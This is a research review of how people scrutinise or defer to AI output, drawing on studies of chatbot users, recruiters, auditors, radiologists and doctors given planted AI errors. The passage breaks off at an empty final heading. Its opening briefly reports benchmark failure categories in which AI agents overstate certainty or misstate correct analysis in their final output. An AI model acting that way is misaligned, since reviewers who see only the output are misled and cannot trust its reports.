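In the documents that set out how their models should behave, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honest expressions of uncertainty, but the models' behavior also depends on what their training rewards. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, includes overconfidence among its categories of failure, defined as presenting an answer as certain when the evidence doesn't justify that. Another category covers agents that do all of the analysis correctly but misstate the result in the final output, an error that a reviewer who sees only that output would have little chance of noticing.

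### What users question in real conversations

The best-known evidence on finished output comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) published its AI Fluency Index in February. In this case "fluency" means skill in using AI, not ease of reading. The researchers worked from a list of 24 behaviours that they regard as signs of safe and effective use, of which 11 are visible in a chat. They then looked for those 11 in 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, all from one week and all with several exchanges. (The report dates the week to January 2026 in its main text and to January 2025 in a footnote.)

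In 1,209 of these conversations, or 12.3%, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how users' behaviour differed between these conversations and the other 8,621.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
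| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more direction but questioned the result less, though the differences in questioning were modest. They pointed out missing context 5.2 percentage points less often than the other group, a difference of about one conversation in 19.

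Across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context as users who did not. Refinement was more common when Claude produced an artifact, so one might have expected more questions in those conversations.

The comparison also helps separate the views. Every user in the sample knew they were talking to Claude, so a general tendency to defer to machines cannot by itself explain why they questioned some output less than the rest.

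Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Polished, working output may seem to need no further questions, as this view predicts. People may also ask for artifacts in tasks where accuracy matters less, such as designing a screen layout. Or they may check artifacts outside the chat by running the code, testing the app or showing the document to a colleague. The last possibility is a serious problem for the view, because the index counts asking Claude whether code is correct as checking but doesn't count running the code, which is a far better check.

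The results are also correlational, and come from users who were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each behaviour was present, so the counts depend on how it classified the conversations. The researchers manually reviewed 200 chats that their screening step had excluded, but this could not show how accurately the model recognised a challenge to Claude's reasoning.

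Biswas and Lin found a similar pattern for writing in a much larger collection of conversations. They used a language model to classify the user's message after each chatbot answer as accepting, checking or challenging it. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, Biswas and Lin then picked out the tenth with the highest rates of checking and challenging. This group included about 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing request. As with artifacts, this may be partly because users supply the facts themselves in many writing requests and so have little to verify.

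Other results from the same study count against a strong version of the view. Answers that expressed uncertainty drew slightly more checking, but the features that Biswas and Lin recorded were poor predictors of what the user did next. Predictions based on them scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Those based on the topic, the type of request and the point reached in the conversation scored 0.592, which is still weak. However, the recorded features were things like links, hedges and appeals to authority, rather than overall polish. If nearly all chatbot answers are fluent, comparing them cannot show how users would have treated a clumsy one.

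### Length, tone and layout

Experiments can vary the wording while keeping the answer the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, based only on its explanation. Each participant judged 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects or trivia. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

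In the first experiment, participants saw the models' default explanations and generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same scale from chance to perfection. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

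The second experiment varied length and tone separately. The explanations opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure, or not sure. They were long, short, or limited to the answer and that statement. For the multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34.

Confident wording raised participants' belief in the answers. This was a sensible response to the confidence the model expressed, and participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. Explanation length is a better test of a surface effect. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right from wrong. They scored 0.54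 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These participants mostly lacked knowledge of the subjects. In the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right less often than the model was (33% against 39%). People who can't judge the content have little to go on except how it looks, so the effect on specialists could be smaller. The models were also much older and weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes but write better explanations for the ones that remain, so the effect could now be larger or smaller.

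Other research is consistent with this view. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which people became more confident after seeing a model's answer, especially when they also saw the model's stated confidence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase reliance on AI and expressions of uncertainty can reduce it.

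But clear presentation can also expose errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users looked for flaws in an AI's data analysis. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Eight of nine participants noticed this when the answer clearly separated the AI's steps, compared with five of ten who saw an earlier version without that format. The samples were small and the format helped little with the other flaws, but the result suggests that headings and lists can help reviewers if they show what the system did. A smooth summary of the same analysis would probably have hidden the fact that the AI tested only one price.

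### Style and label varied separately

These experiments on wording didn't vary the supposed author, so they can't show whether style matters more than the label. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied both in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice for eight personal-finance situations in three styles. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style structured and based on principles, and the forum style informal and based on personal experience. For each situation, all three versions had the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning. Some of the 285 American adults saw correct labels, some saw wrong labels and some saw none. Each person rated four pieces of advice on ten scales, including readability, quality, trust and willingness to rely on the advice.

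Among people who saw no label, advice in the expert style did better than advice in the AI style on eight of the ten scales, with differences of up to 0.60 in d. Correct labels added little. Advice in the AI style received higher ratings for overall quality and for how well it fitted the situation when it was wrongly labelled as human. Differences between the styles were most visible under the AI label, which may mean that people read more critically when they think an AI wrote something. Kapadia and colleagues describe this last analysis as exploratory, so it is only tentative evidence, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the AI label lowered scrutiny.

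The experiment supports the idea that people judge advice by how it is written. It gives less support to the claim that AI prose is especially persuasive, because the AI style was rated worse than the expert style on nine of the ten scales with all the labelling conditions combined. The styles also differed in tone, structure and phrasing all at once, so it is impossible to say which feature made the difference.

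Higher ratings don't necessarily mean less checking. Kapadia and colleagues gave every style the same sound content and planted no errors. They also studied members of the public, not financial professionals. Researchers could test this view directly by giving professionals the same flawed memo in a polished and a rough version, telling them that the same person wrote both, and counting how many errors they caught in each.

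## The view that checking less is a reasonable saving of effort

A lawyer with thirty AI drafts to approve this week can't trace every statement to its source, and according to this view she shouldn't try. Most of the drafts are probably fine, and an hour spent confirming a correct memo is an hour she can't spend on another client. If she approves some drafts without checking them and one turns out to be wrong, she may still have followed a good policy and had bad luck. Whether she checks too little depends on how much checking would be worth her time.

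### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, h the chance that a check finds it, L the loss if it gets through and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × h × L > c

The average loss that a check prevents is p × h × L, where p is the chance of a serious error, h is the share of serious errors that the check finds, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Suppose that checking a memo about a tenant's lease takes a lawyer 20 minutes and finds 70% of serious errors, and that an error that gets through takes a working week (2,400 minutes) to put right. Then h × L is 1,680 minutes, and checking saves time overall if p is above 20/1,680, or about 1.2%. If 2% of such memos contain a serious error, a check prevents an average loss of 33.6 minutes, which is more than the 20 minutes it takes. If only 1% do, it prevents an average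 loss of 16.8 minutes, and the lawyer is better off without it.

So if about 1% of the memos are seriously wrong, she should approve them unchecked. Someone who investigated only one of the wrong memos would find that she had accepted a machine's output that the lease in the next folder contradicted, which would look just like automation bias.

The break-even point moves a long way when the circumstances change.

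| Kind of check | c (minutes) | h | L (minutes) | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the memo with the lease | 20 | 0.7 | 2,400 | 1.2% |
| The same, with the relevant clause shown beside each statement | 2 | 0.7 | 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Read the memo through without opening the lease | 5 | 0.1 | 2,400 | 2.1% |
| Do the research again from scratch | 120 | 0.95 | 2,400 | 5.3% |
| Compare the memo with the lease when an error would cost ten weeks | 20 | 0.7 | 24,000 | 0.12% |

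These figures are invented. In the third row, reading the memo through takes a quarter of the time of a proper check but is still a worse use of time, because it finds so little. A reviewer who doesn't have time for the full check may do better to skip checking than to read the memo twice.

### Complacency as too little sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made a similar argument about complacency in 2000. They held that a missed signal doesn't show that the observer was complacent. Anyone monitoring several things has to look away from each some of the time, and will miss some events even with the best schedule for checking them. A person is complacent only if they look less often than that schedule requires, so a researcher has to work out the best schedule before calling anyone complacent.

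An auditor who checks one invoice in 20 will miss about 95% of the false ones, whether that rate follows a sound plan or comes from laziness when the risk called for checking one in five.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this idea to a flight simulation in which a machine handled one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, which gives a best strategy to compare people with. By this standard, people in earlier experiments who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they improved over time, which the article treats as inconsistent with complacency. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can improve throughout a session and still check too little at the end.

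Skitka's aided students seem to have checked too little even by Moray and Inagaki's standard. Checking a gauge took only a glance. Students without an aid missed only about 3% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and they kept the moving target centred as well as the aided students did. Looking at the gauges less often therefore had no benefit that the experiment measured. The aided students also believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong. Someone who believes that and can check with a glance should check nearly every time, unless she hardly cares about the result.

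The students may hardly have cared, since their mistakes could not cause a crash. That explanation is less plausible for the professional pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message. Delay is dangerous if a fire is real, so checking carried a risk, but the pilots later said that shutting down the engine was the riskier choice.

### Making checks cheaper or dearer

If people are saving effort sensibly, they should check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw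 only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When people were not shown the route, they followed wrong suggestions more often on harder mazes, as one would expect if they were avoiding work. Showing the route made no difference on small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Tracing a line across a maze that size is much quicker than finding the way out. The later studies found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money.

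Most earlier experiments had found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that some of those results have a simpler cause. Checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so it saved no work. The routes in their maze experiments were unusually easy to check, because anyone who followed a wrong one could see where it broke the rules. A lawyer can't check the reasons in a generated memo that way unless the memo quotes the notice clause and links to the page of the lease it came from.

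In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) made disagreeing with the AI take more effort for some participants. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

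People who had to supply the right figure let more wrong figures through, as this view predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once a statistical model accounted for personal characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people accept more suggestions, right or wrong, without making them less accurate overall. Some may have thought they had found a mistake, looked for the right figure and discovered that the AI had already given it.

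A reviewer who rejects a draft often has to rewrite it, which takes far longer than typing a number. The effort of checking therefore includes the work of fixing any problems she finds. If she dreads the rewrite, she has a reason not to look too closely.

In this experiment, Beck and colleagues offered some participants a 75p bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth 7.5p on average and had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small. The task may also have depended on knowledge that effort could not supply. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise.

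Those rates are real examples of h, though they come from online workers, not accountants. With the lease memo's other numbers, the break-even point would be 1.0% at a detection rate of 82% and 2.7% at a rate of 31%. So a check may be worth making for slips but not for errors of principle, unless someone better qualified looks for those.

### The recruiters and the better AI

A reviewer who follows this rule will check a good system less than a poor one. Dell'Acqua argued in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, that this can make the final decisions worse. In his model, a recruiter sees a machine's prediction about a candidate. She can follow it, or spend effort C to judge the candidate herself and be certain of getting it right. She judges the candidate herself only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds C. This is the same rule as before, with h and L both set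 to 1.

Suppose C is 0.1, or a tenth of the value of a right decision. If the machine has a 20% chance of being wrong about each candidate, the recruiter judges them all herself and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 5%, she judges none of them and 5% of her decisions are wrong, so the better machine leads to worse decisions. She is still better off, because she gave up 5 points of accuracy and saved effort worth 10 points. Her employer, who wants good hires and doesn't feel her effort, is worse off.

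To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included test scores, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew which. A fourth group had a perfect AI. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so he could measure how much they looked at and how long they took.

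Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application, clicked more and followed the AI less often than those with the 85% AI. They were also slightly more accurate. The gap was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on the number of correct decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI.

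Some retellings of this famous result have exaggerated it. Every kind of AI improved performance on average, but Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI. Collins estimates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. These differences are small, and the gap between 74.4% and the 85% that the better AI would have scored alone is larger.

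On these figures, the recruiters with the better AI deferred to it too little. They looked closely at fewer applications than their colleagues did, but overruled the AI often enough to lose about 11 points of accuracy. Dell'Acqua's model can't produce this outcome because he assumed that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer, whereas the real recruiters, without help, were right less than three-quarters of the time.

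The simple rule needs the same correction, because it includes the errors that a check removes but not the ones it adds. Suppose 2% of the lease memos are seriously wrong, the lawyer's check also makes 1% of the sound ones wrong, and each new error also loses a week of work. The added errors lose 23.5 minutes per memo on average (0.98 × 0.01 × 2,400), which brings the total time lost to checking to 43.5 minutes. The check saves only 33.6 minutes, so it is no longer worthwhile. The correction matters most when the reviewer knows less than the system does.

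Collins also doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. Besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes", so the wording may have mattered more than the figures.

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still cites the paper as a working paper, although the HBS AI Institute at Harvard presents it as foundational research. In a loosely related test, Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three suggestions all right for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no measurable difference to how people handled the next seven. But three suggestions are a short record, and participants who missed the early errors could not learn from them.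 When Jones and colleagues gave people the correct answer after every conversation, they did rely less on an AI with a poor record.

### Why reviewers get the sum wrong

The rule can justify skipping a check only if its inputs are roughly right, and the lawyer has no easy way to estimate p. If 5% of her memos contain a serious error, there is a 60% chance that the first ten will contain none. To be 95% sure that p was below the break-even point of 1.2%, she would need about 250 memos in a row without a serious error. She would also have to check each one well enough to catch any serious error, and few people have that kind of record for a tool they started using last year.

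So they probably go by other things, perhaps how finished a draft looks or their general opinion of AI. Appearance can mislead badly: Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. For opinions about AI, Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task for the 1,230 participants who took part in both stages. Although everyone judged the same seven tables, those who liked AI missed more of the wrong suggestions. Sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were estimating p from the evidence.

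A wrong estimate also lasts longer if it is too low. Suppose the lawyer thinks that 5% of the memos are seriously wrong when the true figure is 1%. She checks them, finds few errors and relaxes. If she thinks the figure is 1% when it is really 5%, she stops checking and doesn't discover her mistake until an error does some damage. Checking a few memos at random would give her the missing information, even if no single check seemed worth the time.

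The rule also treats each draft as a separate risk, but the same mistake can appear in many drafts. If the system misreads a landlord's standard notice clause, it may put the same wrong notice period into the memos for all 50 tenants in the building. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found that errors were more systematic when people corrected machine-suggested labels than when they worked unaided. A check on the first memo might save the lawyer from losing a week 50 times over, which would lower the break-even point for that check from 1.2% to about 0.024%.

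The person who saves the time is often not the one who bears the loss. Suppose the client bears nine-tenths of the loss from a wrong memo. The lawyer's own share is 240 minutes, so a 20-minute check is worthwhile for her only when p, the chance of an error, is above 12%. At 5%, skipping the check is sensible for her but bad for the two of them together, because the check would save 84 minutes on average. A tight deadline has a similar effect, since it makes the lawyer's time more valuable to her without reducing the client's loss from an error.

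A reviewer who is trying to use her time well could make all of these mistakes, which makes the view hard to refute. It fits the results on mazes and recruiters, where effort changed with how hard checking was, the pay and the quality of the AI. It also explains why so many people accept a chatbot's answer to a puzzle when nothing is at stake.

This view explains people's confidence less well. Someone who skips a check to save time should know she has taken a risk and be less sure of that answer than of one she has worked through. But in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to an AI made people more confident.

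A defender of the view can reply that participants' confidence was reasonable because they expected the AI to be right. This is plausible for the first few questions, but less convincing for Shaw and Nave's participants as a whole, whose confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Unwarranted confidence also matters in practice. A lawyer who knows she hasn't checked the notice period can tell the client so, or go back to the lease when something in the next letter looks odd. She will probably do neither if she has come to feel sure of it.

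## The view that professionals trust AI too little, and the trials that test it

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment lost accuracy by overruling the better AI too often, and some researchers think professionals usually err by trusting AI too little. Overruling an AI's correct diagnosis can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one, but the first mistake attracts less attention because it looks like independent judgement.

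### Losing faith in a formula

Long before chatbots, researchers knew that simple formulas often forecast better than experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average when predicting health and behaviour. People still often prefer the human forecast, which Dietvorst and colleagues call algorithm aversion.

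In the first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted how well past students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, a second made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

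People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, although its predictions missed by 22 percentile points on average and theirs missed by 27. The same thing happened when people forecast airline passenger numbers, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 83% of them saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

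On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own larger mistakes affected people's confidence in themselves much less. People who had not seen the model make mistakes were more confident in it than in themselves, so they did not start out averse to it. This fits the finding by Logg and colleagues that lay people gave extra weight to advice from an algorithm, because nobody in that experiment had seen the algorithm fail. A lawyer who has just found an invented citation may therefore be too suspicious of her next ten AI drafts, while a colleague who has found nothing wrong trusts them too much.

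These people were laboratory participants and online workers, and they had to commit to one forecaster before they saw the predictions that would count. A reviewer, by contrast, reads each draft before she decides what to do with it, and she can change the parts she dislikes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A lawyer can change anything in a generated memo, so she may lose her reluctance once she has rewritten two sentences, whether or not she has checked the notice period.

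### Auditors and evidence from a machine

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the Big 4 accounting firms, who had four years' experience on average. They imagined auditing a bank that had set aside too little money for bad loans. Their own firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the firm's valuation specialists had produced this evidence, and others that its AI system had. The evidence and the description of its reliability were the same for both groups. The bank wanted no change to its figures, and each auditor had to propose an adjustment.

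The experiment also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. In one version, loan officers had used their own judgement and a mixture of methods. In the other, the bank had applied detailed market data uniformly. Both versions produced the same inflated values. The table shows the average adjustment auditors proposed, in millions of dollars.

| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
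|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgement | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Uniform market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |

When the bank's method looked systematic, identical evidence moved auditors $8.6 million less if it came from the AI. When the method was looser, the source made no reliable difference. The auditors who discounted the AI moved towards the bank's own estimate, which rested on the two most favourable of three property price indices, rather than forming an independent view. So they under-relied on the AI by accepting the bank's tidy work too readily, much as one would expect if a finished look lowers scrutiny.

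The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly recall who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. With those people included, the difference between the two rows is not statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so most were reacting to their idea of AI rather than to a tool they knew.

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. When the researchers asked highly experienced auditors to rank their own skills, most put analytical thinking near the top and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Audit firms now praise the skills these auditors ranked low. The researchers suspected that senior auditors discount AI because it makes them feel out of date.

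To test this, they asked some auditors to write about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. All then read advice from a valuation specialist, who warned that a client had chosen an aggressive discount rate (the rate for converting future income into today's value). The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, but in some versions the specialist had relied more heavily on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the AI-heavy advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strengths did not. Moone (2026), in *Study*, adds that the researchers ran two such paper-based experiments with auditors from major firms in the Netherlands, and that the second included a neutral task, describing their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-heavy advice more weight than the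 neutral group did.

This is evidence that a professional can reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. But the advice came from a human colleague who used AI, and an auditor may judge such a colleague differently from a system she consults herself. Discounting the advice also made the auditors less sceptical of the client, the opposite of what most people would expect from distrust of AI.

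Other people in finance showed no aversion to AI. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, valued a fictitious company's patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. Executives who read that the company used only human specialists found an estimate from the auditor's AI about as reasonable as one from a human auditor. Those who read that the company used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI. Familiarity with AI seems to matter, even when it is only part of the scenario.

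### Radiologists who kept their own opinion

The strongest evidence for under-reliance comes from tests of professionals on their own kind of work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases and background information about the patient for others. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

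A simple example shows why these are different mistakes. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at one and puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI puts it at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If both are well calibrated and have used entirely different evidence, she should multiply the odds:

1/4 × 4 = 1, or a 50% chance

If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she uses the square root of its odds:

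1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or a 33% chance

Now suppose she and the AI both say 80% because they noticed the same shadow. Multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, but this counts the shadow twice, and the right answer is still close to 80%. So she changes her mind too little when the AI disagrees with her and becomes too sure of herself when it agrees. Only the first mistake is a case of trusting AI too little.

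*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight when updating their beliefs. Its reanalysis of the radiologists' data found suggestive signs of the other updating patterns seen in that experiment. Agarwal and colleagues argue from their own results that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both.

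Professionals can also gain little from using a language model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with the usual sources alone. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions, and the trial could not establish which. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the gap between a doctor and a model alone may now be wider.

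The reluctance may fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as one hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

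However, a lower rejection rate does not show that the radiologists judged the flags more accurately. If 15% of the flags were false, radiologists who rejected 30% of all flags would have been wrong in at least half of those rejections, and radiologists who rejected only 12% would have accepted at least a fifth of the false flags. So a fall from 30% to 12% could mean that they had stopped trusting the software too little, that they had started trusting it too much, or both. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how well radiologists read scans.

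### Doctors given wrong advice

Trials that plant mistakes in the AI's output give a very different impression. In the best known, which Sánchez describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

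| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, and even the most experienced readers got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But both columns describe images that came with a suggestion, so the gap between them includes the help that readers got from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The table also contains evidence of under-reliance, because every group rated about a fifth of the images wrongly even when the suggestion was right.

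A smaller study measured omission errors and included an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Eye-tracking showed that the prompts changed where readers looked only when they were wrong. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI failures, but the readers behaved much like Skitka's students when the cockpit aid stayed silent.

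A larger study of professionals found the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were without help. Right advice had a much larger effect in the other direction. Liu's team describe it as raising the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. The figure makes more sense as an odds ratio, which would raise an even chance of being right to about 91%.

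Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, also covered by Sánchez, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model as they wished. For some of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done, so the course may still have helped a good deal.

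Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the reviewer's. They gave doctors drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors, and doctors sent out replies that still contained the errors. A mammogram reader can form her own opinion from the image on the screen, but a doctor reading a fluent reply about a patient's medicine usually has to open the record to learn that something is wrong with it.

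In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Sánchez takes this as a sign that the problem lies in how clinicians use advice when they are uncertain, whoever gives it.

### What doctors get wrong without help

A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently, especially in a hard case, so some apparent automation bias is coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 voice consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with a language model playing the patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at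 random, the doctor could see an AI assistant's diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, the assistant still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

Doctors submitted up to three diagnoses for each patient. The right one was among them in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The assistant's favoured diagnosis was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and their own first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those, or 57%. But doctors also made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations, or 40%, where its diagnosis was wrong but hidden from them, so the 57% figure alone would exaggerate automation bias.

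Seeing the wrong diagnosis therefore added about 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, so the difference could be due to chance. The counts Cusacovich's team published allow a similar comparison for right diagnoses, assuming the assistant was right in the remaining consultations.

| The assistant's favoured diagnosis | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when hidden | Matched it when visible | Difference (percentage points) |
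|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | +16 |
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 |

Seeing the assistant suggest a diagnosis made doctors more likely to give it, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. On these raw figures, they benefited mainly because the assistant was right more often than not, and they showed little ability to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. The numbers are small, so there could be a real difference in how doctors judged right and wrong suggestions that the figures don't show.

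One of the trial's three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Doctors in the unaided group could not look anything up, although they could in a real surgery, so the assistant probably looked more helpful than it would be in practice.

### Why the results point in different directions

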